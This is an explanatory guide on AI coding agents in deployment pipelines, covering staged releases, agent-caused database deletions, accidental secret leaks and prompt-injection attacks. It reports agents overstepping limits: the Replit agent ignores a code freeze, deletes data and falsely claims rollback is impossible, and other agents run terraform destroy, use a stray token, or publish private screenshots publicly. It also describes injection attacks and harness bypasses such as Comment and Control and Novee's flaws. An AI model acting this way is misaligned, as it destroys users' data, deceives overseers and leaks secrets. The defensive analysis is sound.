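These results suggest that a model is better than a tired person at approving routine commands, but it isn't good enough to be the only safeguard for a production database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

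### Releasing to 1% of traffic

Once the owner approves the release, the pipeline sends a small share of customers to the new version and leaves the rest on the old one. Engineers call this a staged or canary release. Suppose the shop now gets a million requests an hour. Normally 0.1% of them fail, but a fault in the new checkout raises this to 1% on the new version. The table shows what happens in ten minutes.

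| Share on the new version | Requests | Errors expected normally | Errors with the fault | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,667 | 2 | 17 | 15 |
| 100% | 166,667 | 167 | 1,667 | 1,500 |

Seventeen errors instead of two is a clear signal, and the fault causes only 15 failed requests instead of 1,500. The pipeline could roll back automatically if it counts eight or more errors in the ten minutes. If errors occur independently, this rule would catch the fault more than 99% of the time and stop only about one in 3,000 healthy releases. But one customer repeatedly reloading a broken page could produce eight errors, so it's worth counting affected customers as well.

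Smaller faults take more traffic to detect. If the error rate only doubled, to 0.2%, the rule would catch it about 2% of the time. An hour at 10% of traffic would cover 100,000 requests, and 200 errors would stand out clearly from the usual 100. This is a good reason to increase the share in steps instead of going straight from 1% to everyone.

A small shop that gets 1,000 requests an hour would need about a week to collect the same 1,667 requests with a 1% release. It would learn more by releasing to half its customers at a quiet time, with someone watching, or by placing a few test orders on the live site.

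Error counts also miss faults that don't produce errors. A checkout page that charges $20 when it should charge $18 still loads normally. For discount codes, the pipeline should also monitor the average discount and check for any refund larger than the original payment.

Even an ordinary rollback needs some planning. If the shop returns to a version whose refund code doesn't account for discounts, customers who have already used a discount code could get back more than they paid. It would be safer to release the updated refund code first and put discount codes behind a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on or off without replacing the program. The shop could then stop accepting discount codes but still calculate refunds correctly. The old version also has to work with changes to the database, so the shop should add new columns before releasing code that needs them and delete old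 ones only when no version it might return to uses them.

### Damage that rollback can't undo

A staged release limits harm that grows with the number of requests, but some harm takes only one request. The old and new versions usually share a database, so a single request to the new version could delete everyone's orders, and rolling back the program wouldn't restore them. Similarly, if the new checkout page displays the payment key, one visitor can copy it, and the shop has to replace the key.

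An agent with direct access to production can also do this kind of damage without releasing anything. In the best-known cases, the deletion never went through a pipeline, so no release gate could have stopped it.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent then deleted the application's production database, which by SaaStr's account held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

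Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing in the platform enforced it. When some database queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that rollback was impossible. Rollback worked, and SaaStr recovered its data. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. A person who has just lost a database should check the platform's documentation or ask its support staff rather than rely on the agent that deleted it.

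The agent had no separate development database, so it tested its work on the database that held the live data, which SaaStr says it never expected. Within days, Replit announced that it would automatically separate development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a development database, while the published application uses its own production database. SaaStr also asked for an enforceable code freeze and doubted that the other changes would provide one. But an agent that ignores a freeze can do much less harm when the databases are separate.

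### A deleted course platform in February 2026

The engineer Alexey Grigorev was watching when an agent deleted the infrastructure behind DataTalks.Club, a site for online courses. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026), is unusually complete.

The site ran on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and Grigorev managed it with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. Claude Code had advised keeping a new website separate from the course platform, but Grigorev put both in one Terraform set-up to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. On the evening of 26 February, the following happened:

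1. Grigorev was using a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing resources as missing and began creating duplicates.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. While it worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform.
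5. The agent said that deleting everything through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler", and ran `terraform destroy`.

Grigorev saw this message and let the command run, because it seemed logical to remove the duplicates with the tool that had created them. The command deleted the database and its automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' work, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. AWS's support staff found a copy that wasn't visible in Grigorev's account and restored it about 24 hours later.

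Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to the small set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake started the trouble, but on its own it had only created some duplicates. The missing safeguards were deletion protection, a setting that makes the cloud provider refuse to delete a database until someone turns the setting off, and a backup that Terraform couldn't delete.

Grigorev already knew which command the agent was running but misunderstood what it would delete, so an approval prompt probably wouldn't have helped. A list of the affected resources might have helped, since a similar list had exposed the first mistake an hour earlier.

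Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and set up independent backups. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and queries it to check that the backup is usable. Agents no longer run Terraform commands, and Grigorev reads each plan and runs the commands himself.

Two months later, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database in a similar way. An agent working on something else found a token on a developer's machine and used it to delete the storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website, but a deletion through its programming interface took effect at once. The token also gave access to the whole account. Computing's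 *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered all the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. Agents are much more likely than people to use that interface, so a safeguard that exists only on a website does little to restrain them.

### Few merge gates or strict ones?

Lopopolo describes OpenAI's million-line project as having "minimal blocking merge gates" and pull requests that stay open only briefly. Agents often merge their own work. When a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the change.

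The team merges about 25 changes a day, so a change that waits a day for review has to fit into a program that has changed about 25 times in the meantime. But rerunning failed tests can hide real bugs. For example, if a bug sometimes lets two customers use the same single-use discount code, a test for it may fail only half the time. When the test does fail, a single rerun will pass half the time and hide the bug.

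*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had an outage because of AI code. Supporters of strict gates can cite this figure, but it is weak evidence for any particular gate, because it doesn't show which checks would have prevented those outages, and code written by people causes outages too.

Suppose a review costs $50 of someone's time and catches a bad change in 5 out of 100 pull requests. The team then spends $1,000 for each bad change it catches, so the review is worthwhile if such a change would cost more than that to repair after release. A misaligned button would cost far less, but overcharging a thousand customers could easily cost more. Delays and wrongly rejected changes add to the cost of review, and a staged release reduces its value by catching some of the same faults cheaply.

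It makes sense to use few gates when the team can detect and reverse a mistake quickly and few people depend on the product, as with OpenAI's internal beta. Changes to payments, customer data, permissions and the pipeline itself warrant strict gates. One repository can use both, so the shop's agent could merge a new page layout as soon as the automated checks pass, while a change to refunds waits for the owner's approval.

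The shop can also merge changes freely if it keeps unfinished features switched off and requires the owner's approval just before the release to customers. This works only if merging and releasing are separate steps. If the pipeline deploys every merge automatically, the merge gate is the last check before changes reach customers, so it needs to be strict.

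## How agents leak secrets by accident

The shop's agent can leak a secret while doing what the developer asked, even without a faulty release or an attacker. The shop has secrets on the live server, in the pipeline and on the developer's laptop, where a file called `.env` holds the database password and the payment key for local testing.

More copies of a secret then build up on the same machine. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed data that malware had stolen from 6,943 machines, more than half of them pipeline runners. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files, build outputs and tool caches.

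### Code commits

The simplest leak is a key written straight into the code. Suppose the agent can't get a payment test to pass and replaces the first of these lines with the second:

```
client = PaymentClient(key=os.environ["PAYMENT_KEY"])
client = PaymentClient(key="the-real-key")
```

The test passes, and the next commit puts the key into the repository. Deleting the key in a later commit doesn't help much because Git keeps the old version, so the shop has to replace the key.

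GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, up 34% on the year before. Commits grew by 43% to 1.94 billion, so secrets per commit fell slightly. GitGuardian also found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. People probably take less care when they think nobody outside can look.

The most quoted figure is that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian classes a commit as AI-assisted if it comes from a known AI bot's account or if its message has a "Co-Authored-By" line with an AI tool's email address. The Claude Code figure relies on that line, so if a developer removes it, GitGuardian counts the commit as human.

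The comparison doesn't show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. From April onward, its commits had about twice as many lines as the average, so they would leak about twice as often even if every line were equally likely to contain a secret. Its users may also have differed from other developers. Someone new to programming, or someone starting a project that connects to five outside services, has more chances to leak a key with or without an agent. GitGuardian itself warns against reading the gap as "a simple tool failure", because a person decides what to accept and publish.

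Claude Code's leak rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, roughly equal to the human rate. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. But the number of Claude Code commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so the mix of users must have changed a great deal too.

The 3.2% implies an average of at least 32 secrets per 1,000 commits over the whole year. That is higher than any of the monthly figures, so GitGuardian must have counted the two differently. GitGuardian sells secret detection and benefits from alarming numbers, though reporting that the gap closed does little to help its sales.

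### Agent and MCP configuration files

The shop's developer might want the agent to look up orders without writing a script each time. An MCP server can provide that, but it needs the database password, and the quickest way to supply it is in the configuration file:

```
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "orders": {
      "command": "postgres-mcp",
      "env": {
        "DATABASE_URI":
          "postgresql://shop:PASSWORD@db.example.com/orders"
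      }
    }
  }
}
```

An MCP configuration file kept in the project folder can be committed by accident, along with any secrets in it. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) worked when it found them. Some of the others may have worked too, because many kinds of secret can't be tested automatically. GitGuardian partly blames official set-up guides, which often show a key inside the configuration file or on the command line, so a developer or agent can cause a leak by following the instructions exactly.

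Deleting the password from the file may not remove every copy. Anthropic says Claude Code automatically backs up its configuration files and keeps the five most recent backups.

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md can hold secrets too, according to Radware's *The New .env*. Radware repeatedly saw a note on fixing an "API key invalid" error that listed a placeholder key as the problem. A developer could easily add a real key below it as the solution. That key would then go to the model's provider in every session, even when the task doesn't involve it.

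### Saved command approvals

To get fewer permission prompts, a Claude Code user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", and the harness saves the approval in a file called `.claude/settings.local.json`. The trouble is that it saves the command word for word. If the agent had put the database password in the command, the file might now contain this:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=blue-kettle-42 psql -h db.example.com -c 'SELECT count(*) FROM orders')"
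    ]
  }
}
```

The rule covers only this exact command, so Claude Code asks again when the agent tries to count customers instead of orders. Choosing "don't ask again" then saves another copy of the password.

In early November 2026, the security company Apiiro published a count of how many of these files had reached public GitHub. News reports gave different totals, mostly because they mixed up files and secrets. The clearest breakdown comes from Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 011*:

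| What Apiiro counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Public copies of `settings.local.json` | 104,185 |
| Copies containing a real secret | 1,122 (1.1%) |
| Different secrets in those copies | 1,379 |
| Further secrets in file histories, shared settings and saved transcripts | 1,160 |
| All secrets | 2,539, in 1,994 repositories |

InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the settings files, but that is the number of files. The number of secrets appears to be 1,379, since adding 1,160 to it gives the published total of 2,539.

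More than a third of the secrets were credentials for direct database access, including 379 database passwords and 122 service-role keys for Supabase, a hosted database service. Service-role keys bypass Supabase's usual limits on what each user can see. Apiiro counted a secret as real if an AI reviewer accepted it and it either had a known provider's format or was a password next to a public address. Apiiro didn't test any of the secrets, so some had probably expired, but one organisation confirmed that its key still worked.

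The 1.1% is an average over files of all sizes. Apiiro found a real secret in one in ten files over 8 kilobytes, but in fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes (Cornelißen, *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, 2026). People who have used Claude Code on a project for a long time are therefore most at risk. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code saved the full command this way by default. Anthropic's head of Claude Code has said the company is considering a way to remove secrets (IT Post, *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表*, 2026).

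The same file can leak when a developer publishes a package, a bundle of code for others to install. The security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and found the file in 428 of them. bdtechtalks' *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* reports that 33 of those files contained live credentials.

### Command output that reaches the model

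A secret can also reach the model's provider without anyone saving it to a file, because whatever a script prints goes into the prompt.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, looked for this and other leaks in skills, which are folders of written instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on SkillsMP, an open marketplace, and narrowed it down in four steps:

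1. They searched for words and key formats associated with secrets, which left 8,679 skills.
2. They analysed the instructions and code more closely and kept 3,156 skills that seemed to handle a secret in a risky way, such as passing it to a logging function.
3. They ran each of these in a sandbox with Claude Code and fake secrets. Every fake secret carried a unique marker, so the researchers could see where it went. Each skill had three normal runs and three in which the material it read contained hostile instructions. 1,427 skills showed signs of a leak.
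4. Three researchers compared what each skill did with what its description promised. They judged 907 to be harmless, because the skill sent the secret only where it needed to go. Another 83 were malicious, and 437 had accidental flaws.

The 437 accidentally flawed skills make up 2.6% of the sample, but 237 of them leaked consistently only when they read hostile text. The other 200, or 1.2% of the sample, leaked in at least two of the three normal runs. The paper says that 466 of the 520 affected skills, including the malicious ones, leak during normal execution, but by its run counts only 283 did so reliably.

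The 437 skills had 1,371 separate flaws.

| Flaw | Number | Skills | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing a secret | 1,007 (73.5%) | 352 | A Google Workspace skill prints the user's access tokens |
| Writing a secret into code or documents | 249 (18.2%) | 107 | A web-scraping script contains its author's login cookie |
| Passing a secret insecurely | 110 (8.0%) | 77 | A password on the command line, where other programs on the machine can read it |
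| Leaving a secret in a stray file | 5 (0.4%) | 5 | A skill writes a private signing key to the shared temporary folder |

Printing is so common because programmers often print values to find bugs. A line that prints a token does little harm on a programmer's own screen, but in an agent it puts the token into the conversation, where the model can repeat it in a report or a commit message. Chen and colleagues count disclosure to any recipient the skill doesn't need as a leak, so a token that reached only the model's provider has the same weight in the table as one that anyone can download.

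They also found signs of AI assistance in the commit messages of 72% of the cases with secrets written into code, and concluded that coding assistants spread the habit. That conclusion needs a comparison with skills that had no such secrets. If 72% of those also showed signs of AI assistance, the figure would not be evidence that assistants spread the habit.

Most developers removed these secrets after the researchers reported them, but the secrets remained in more than 50 forks, other people's separate copies of the repositories.

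### Transcripts and logs

If a command prints the shop's database password, the password stays in the session log even after compaction has removed it from the context.

People share such records. Apiiro's total includes secrets from agent transcripts committed to public repositories. A developer might also paste part of a session into a support ticket to ask why a deployment failed, without noticing a token forty lines earlier.

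Of the incidents GitGuardian recorded for 2025, 28% occurred entirely outside code, in places such as Slack and Jira, and only 4% involved a secret that appeared in both code and one of these tools. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents outside code as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code, and suggests that people often share these secrets while fixing something urgent. The figures cover all leaks in these tools, so they don't show how many came from agents.

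### Screenshots

Developers often ask agents for before-and-after screenshots so that reviewers can see what a change looks like. GitHub lets people attach images to a pull request through its website, but coding agents usually work from the command line, where this option didn't exist. Some agents worked around this by putting the images in a new public repository.

*PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security software vendor Glow, found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations, spread across more than 900 repositories. At one large manufacturer, an agent checked a fix to a billing screen and published screenshots showing a utility company's billing records. Glow counted images rather than passwords or keys, so its total can't be compared with Apiiro's. But a screenshot of the shop's payment settings could easily show the payment key.

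Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and Claude Opus 5, using a private version of Minesweeper. The agent explained that GitHub couldn't display images from a private repository in the pull request. It also had to keep everything except one web page out of that repository. It concluded that it had to host the images elsewhere, "so I created a new public repo". This single demonstration used a rather restrictive instruction, and it doesn't show how often agents publish images this way when asked for a screenshot.

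About a third of the organisations had developers using gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for review. At several large organisations, the agent had found the tool by itself. At one software company, more than a dozen agents had saved this workaround as a skill within a week. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features that were months from release.

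Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that GitHub's command-line program can now attach images. That removes the original obstacle, but an agent whose skills include the old method may keep using it.

### Files served to browsers

A web page's code runs on the visitor's computer, so the visitor can read all of it. Suppose the shop's agent writes a checkout page that contacts the payment company directly from the browser. The page needs a key, and the agent puts the secret one in the page's code. Payments work and the tests pass, but any customer who opens the browser's developer tools can copy the key.

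Payment companies usually issue a second key for use in web pages, which is safe to publish because it can do very little. The agent has to be able to tell the two keys apart. When a request needs the secret key, the page should send the request to the shop's server, which adds the key and contacts the payment company.

Roleke (2025), in *LLM Coding Agents Are Munching Your Secrets*, cites a finding by the security company RedHunt Labs that one in five websites made with "vibe-coding" platforms exposed secrets. These platforms build a site from a description, and their users may never read the code. Most of the exposed secrets were keys for AI services, which a stranger could use at the owner's expense. The one-in-five figure is more than a year old, and the sites' makers were probably less experienced than a professional team.

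### What a repository scanner can't see

A secret scanner searches text for strings that look like passwords or keys. Some are easy to recognise, such as Amazon's access keys, many of which begin with `AKIA`. For the rest, the scanner looks for random-seeming strings and for nearby words such as "password". The shop should scan its repository, because scanning catches many ordinary mistakes and takes little effort. But a repository scan leaves gaps in most of the channels above.

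| Where the secret is | Why the scan can miss it |
|---|---|
| A saved shell command | A password like `blue-kettle-42` has no known format and doesn't look random |
| A script's output | The code contains only `print(token)`, and the token itself appears when the script runs |
| A transcript or support ticket | It's on a laptop or in another company's service |
| A published package | It can include files that nobody committed |
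| A screenshot | Most scanners read text, not images |
| An employee's personal account | The company scans only its own repositories; 93% of Glow's cases involved a personal account |
| A web page's code | The build can insert the key after the commit |

Scanners are also slow to support new key formats. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek, an AI company that had quickly become popular, and says GitHub's own protection is more likely to miss keys from new providers.

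Leaks in skills can be even harder to spot because they may depend on the instructions and code together. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to pass the user's key to a function, and the function might print everything it receives, but neither looks wrong alone. In Chen and colleagues' study, finding the problem in 76.3% of the affected skills required reading both the instructions and the code.

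The shop can use the researchers' method to look for its own leaks. It could give the agent fake secrets with unique markers, have it do a week's typical work, and then search the transcripts, packages, web pages and outgoing traffic for those markers. The search would miss markers that were in images or that a program had encoded, but it would catch a secret that appears only while the agent is running.

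### Why telling the agent to be careful is a weak control

Adding "Never expose secrets" to AGENTS.md takes a minute and may prevent some leaks, such as a key written into the code. But in several of the cases above, the model never chose to expose anything. A person approved the command that contained the password, and the harness saved it. Cornelißen reports that Apiiro got the same result with Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so a better model doesn't fix the problem. And when a script unexpectedly prints a token, the token is in the conversation before the model can recognise it.

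Even when the model does make the choice, it may not see that the instruction applies to what it is doing. The agent in Glow's test knew that the repository was private but treated this as a technical obstacle to showing the reviewers their pictures. A rule about "secrets" might not have made it think of a screenshot. Salle and colleagues' results suggest another weakness, since compaction can drop a prohibition given only in conversation.

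Preventing leaks also requires a much higher success rate than most of an agent's work. An agent can try again after a failed test, but if a key has been public for an hour, a stranger may already have it. Suppose the instruction works in 99% of tasks that involve a secret, and the agent does 200 such tasks a month. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one leak that month is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%.

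A permission rule is stronger, because the harness enforces it. Anthropic's example Claude Code settings forbid the agent from reading `.env`. But the shop's program has to read that file to connect to the database. If the connection fails during a test and the error message includes the full database address, the agent sees the password in it anyway.

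## How outsiders make a pipeline agent give up secrets

An outsider can also cause a leak on purpose, by writing something that the agent will read. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that this becomes dangerous when an agent has all three parts of the trifecta: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. The attacker can then get the agent to fetch the private data and send it to them.

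Willison named "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an attack in which a website runs a visitor's text as part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. They have no equivalent defense against prompt injection, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence of tokens.

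### An agent that answers public issues

Suppose the shop makes its repository public and has an agent answer issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on GitHub. Each new issue starts a workflow that runs the agent on a runner and posts the agent's reply under the issue.

| Part of the trifecta | Where the agent gets it |
|---|---|
| Private data | The runner holds the key that pays for the model and a GitHub token for posting replies |
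| Untrusted text | Anyone with a GitHub account can write an issue |
| A way to send data out | Anyone can read the agent's reply |

This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because the agent needs the key to run, the issue to know what to do, and the token to reply. The standard set-up for Anthropic's *claude-code-security-review*, which looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests, also provides a Claude key and permission to comment. Microsoft points out that some runners also hold cloud credentials or tokens for publishing packages.

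By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows started by a pull request from a fork, according to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. But a workflow started by a new issue can use the repository's secrets, even if a stranger posted the issue.

### Three causes of a leak

If a stranger's issue gets the shop's agent to post its model key, up to three things have gone wrong:

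- The model obeyed instructions in the issue.
- Ordinary code in the harness failed to stop it. For example, the harness might have approved a dangerous command as safe, or kept the key away from one tool but not another.
- The workflow gave the agent more than it needed. An agent that only answers questions about the shop has no reason to run shell commands.

Goel argues that many of the risks come from excessive access, not from new software bugs. In a small test with GPT-5.1, the agent followed instructions planted in repository files in nine of ten runs. In a separate test, it accessed secrets in its environment in all ten runs.

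Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 studies in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* and found that most proposed defences rely on the model's judgement. They also found that the risks grow with an agent's authority.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called "Comment and Control", developed with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. The name is a pun on "command and control", the outside servers that attackers often use to direct malware. This attack needs no such server because it runs entirely through GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked on three agents.

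| Agent | What the outsider could write | What the agent gave up | Reward to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | Anthropic key and GitHub tokens | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | The title of an issue and comments on it | Gemini key | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Text in an issue that GitHub's website doesn't display | Credentials from its environment | $500 |

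The first two agents start automatically. Someone has to assign an issue to Copilot, but that person can't see the hidden instructions.

Copilot also had the most protection. GitHub filtered the secrets in the agent's environment, scanned for secrets and restricted the agent's network access with a firewall, but Guan got past all three. A firewall does little here because the agent needs access to GitHub, where the attacker reads the result.

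According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Guan had reported the Claude problem in October 2025. Anthropic rated the problem 9.4 out of 10 for severity and added a warning to its documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. Anthropic also blocked one command. Google added warnings to Gemini's system prompt. GitHub first said it couldn't reproduce the Copilot attack, then paid the reward and called the problem a known design limitation.

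None of the three companies published an advisory or requested a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* explains that security scanners look for CVE numbers, so a team that has pinned its workflow to an old version of one of these tools may never learn that it is vulnerable.

### Novee's attacks on the vendors' own repositories

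In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference. Meged tested each agent in its maker's own repository with the default settings, so the makers couldn't blame a customer's configuration (Witts, 2026, *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*). A single issue from an outsider could start an attack, according to Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*.

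In all three products, one part of the harness marked something as safe, and a later part used it with more power than the original decision had allowed for.

Meged found three flaws in Claude Code, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. The harness ran 23 checks on shell commands, but these treated one option as harmless text even though the program receiving it could use it to run code. After Anthropic removed the shell, Meged got secrets out through read operations that the harness approved automatically.

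The last flaw has an official record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code had approved the whole Hugging Face website in advance, including pages that an attacker could create, so an attacker could use the site's public download counters to send data out. The record lists the severity as 6.0 out of 10 and notes that reliable exploitation depends on getting untrusted text into the agent's context. Anyone can do that if the pipeline answers public issues.

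Microsoft had found a related gap in April. Claude Code could run shell commands in an isolated environment without the secrets, but its file-reading tool ran outside that environment and could read the Anthropic key. Anthropic fixed this six days after Microsoft reported it.

Gemini CLI, Google's harness, removed secrets from the environment of the programs it started, but those programs could still read them from the harness. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which credits Meged and a researcher at Pillar Security, describes two more flaws. When no person was present, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the settings in whatever folder it was working on, even if the folder came from a stranger's pull request. In a mode that approves actions automatically, it also ignored the details of the user's list of permitted commands, so allowing one harmless shell command in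 effect allowed them all.

The advisory rates the severity at 10.0, the maximum. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, adds that malicious settings could run code on the host machine before the sandbox started.

OpenAI's Codex workflow ran the agent twice in the same folder. An attacker could get the first run to write instructions into AGENTS.md. The second run had more privileges and loaded those instructions as trusted.

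### From demonstration to real theft

Guan's and Meged's attacks were demonstrations. When MITRE's record of the Hugging Face flaw came out in June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed its exploitation as "none". An advisory from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, mentions no reports of active exploitation of the Gemini flaw. This is only mildly reassuring, because attackers can often remove the evidence. Lyons notes that an attacker using Guan's method can change the pull request's title back and delete the agent's comment.

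Microsoft has seen real attempts in public repositories. In one, someone asked an issue-answering agent to add "diagnostic telemetry" to a documentation site. The agent wrote code that would have stolen visitors' login sessions if anyone had merged and published it. The repository was a fork of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test what worked.

The clearest case of actual harm involves Cline, the maker of a coding agent. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives this sequence:

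1. On 21 December 2025, Cline added a Claude agent to sort new issues. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.
2. On 1 January, the security researcher Adnan Khan reported a serious weakness. The agent's workflow couldn't change Cline's code, but it shared a cache (a store of files that later runs reuse) with the workflow that released Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the agent could plant files there for the release workflow, which had access to Cline's publishing tokens.
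3. On 9 February, Khan published the problem after Cline had failed to act on the report. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.
4. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. It also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that Cline's users hadn't asked for.
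5. About eight hours later, Cline had published a clean version and revoked the token.

Cline found no malicious code and no sign that anyone had taken users' data. But an attacker could have used the same token to publish malware in the package, which had about 90,000 downloads a week.

Cline explains how an outsider could have obtained the token but doesn't identify who did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says an unknown person "reportedly exploited" the agent. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* supports that account. By 31 January, more than a week before Khan published, a user had opened and closed several test issues in Cline's repository under the name "glthub-actions", which is easy to mistake for GitHub's own automation.

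Attackers also target developers' own machines. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that hackers planted malware in Microsoft's GitHub repositories, and Microsoft shut down more than 70 of them while it investigated. According to researchers, the malware collected people's credentials when they opened the infected code in a tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, even if they didn't run it. One danger of opening a folder, shown in the Gemini advisory, is that a tool may load settings from it before anyone has looked at them.

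### What each fix changed

| Fix | Cause it addressed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Google added warnings to Gemini's system prompt | The model obeys hostile text | The agent's tools and access |
| Anthropic blocked one command in its security reviewer | Excessive access, in part | Other tools that the review didn't need |
| Anthropic stopped the file-reading tool from opening certain system files | Poor isolation | The key on the runner |
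| Google made users confirm that they trust a folder, and enforced the list of permitted commands | Poor validation | The owner's freedom to permit too much |
| OpenAI put the two Codex runs in separate jobs | Poor isolation | Other teams' workflows with the same design |
| Cline removed its issue-sorting agent, stopped using caches in release workflows and gave up long-lived npm tokens | Excessive access | The work of sorting issues |

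Blocking a single command rarely solves the problem, because the same secret is usually accessible in several ways and an attacker needs only one that the defender missed. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's reviewer would still work in principle with different text, though Guan hadn't tried a complete attack since the fix. Meged's attacks on Claude Code are stronger evidence of this problem, because the second and third each got past a patch.

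Blocking the route by which data leaves has a similar weakness. Willison found that vendors had promptly fixed nearly all the data-theft attacks on their own products, usually this way. But a developer who connects an agent to tools from several suppliers can easily create a new route that none of them controls. Even a single tool can give an agent all three parts of the trifecta. GitHub's own MCP server did, because it could read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests.

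OpenAI's fix may not reach everyone who needs it. OpenAI changed the workflow in its own repository and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input, but teams that copied the old two-run workflow would have to change their own copies. Underhill reports that these copies may still be vulnerable.

### Why a low failure rate is still a problem

Better models help, but those of mid-2026 could still follow malicious instructions in the text they read. In a demonstration described in the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, Claude Code and Codex ran an attacker's code while checking the security of a third-party software library, prompted by instructions the researchers had scattered through its source code. The attack worked with models including Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in the modes where a model approves risky actions in place of a person.

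That demonstration doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. According to a January 2026 analysis of 78 studies, cited by The Next Web, every coding agent tested was vulnerable, and attacks that adapted to the agent's defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. Neither result covers the models released in autumn 2026, which may resist these attacks better.

Even a large improvement might not be enough. Willison notes that sellers often claim their protective filters stop 95% of attacks, which in web security is "very much a failing grade". As with accidental leaks, the risk grows with repeated attempts. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent and equally likely to work.

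| Attempts that the agent resists | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

An attacker can spread those attempts over many repositories. If a thousand repositories use the same agent and it resists 99.9% of attacks, an attacker who files one issue in each has a 63% chance of getting a secret from at least one of them.

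Real attempts aren't independent. A model may refuse the same request every time, but attackers can also learn from each refusal and change their wording, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

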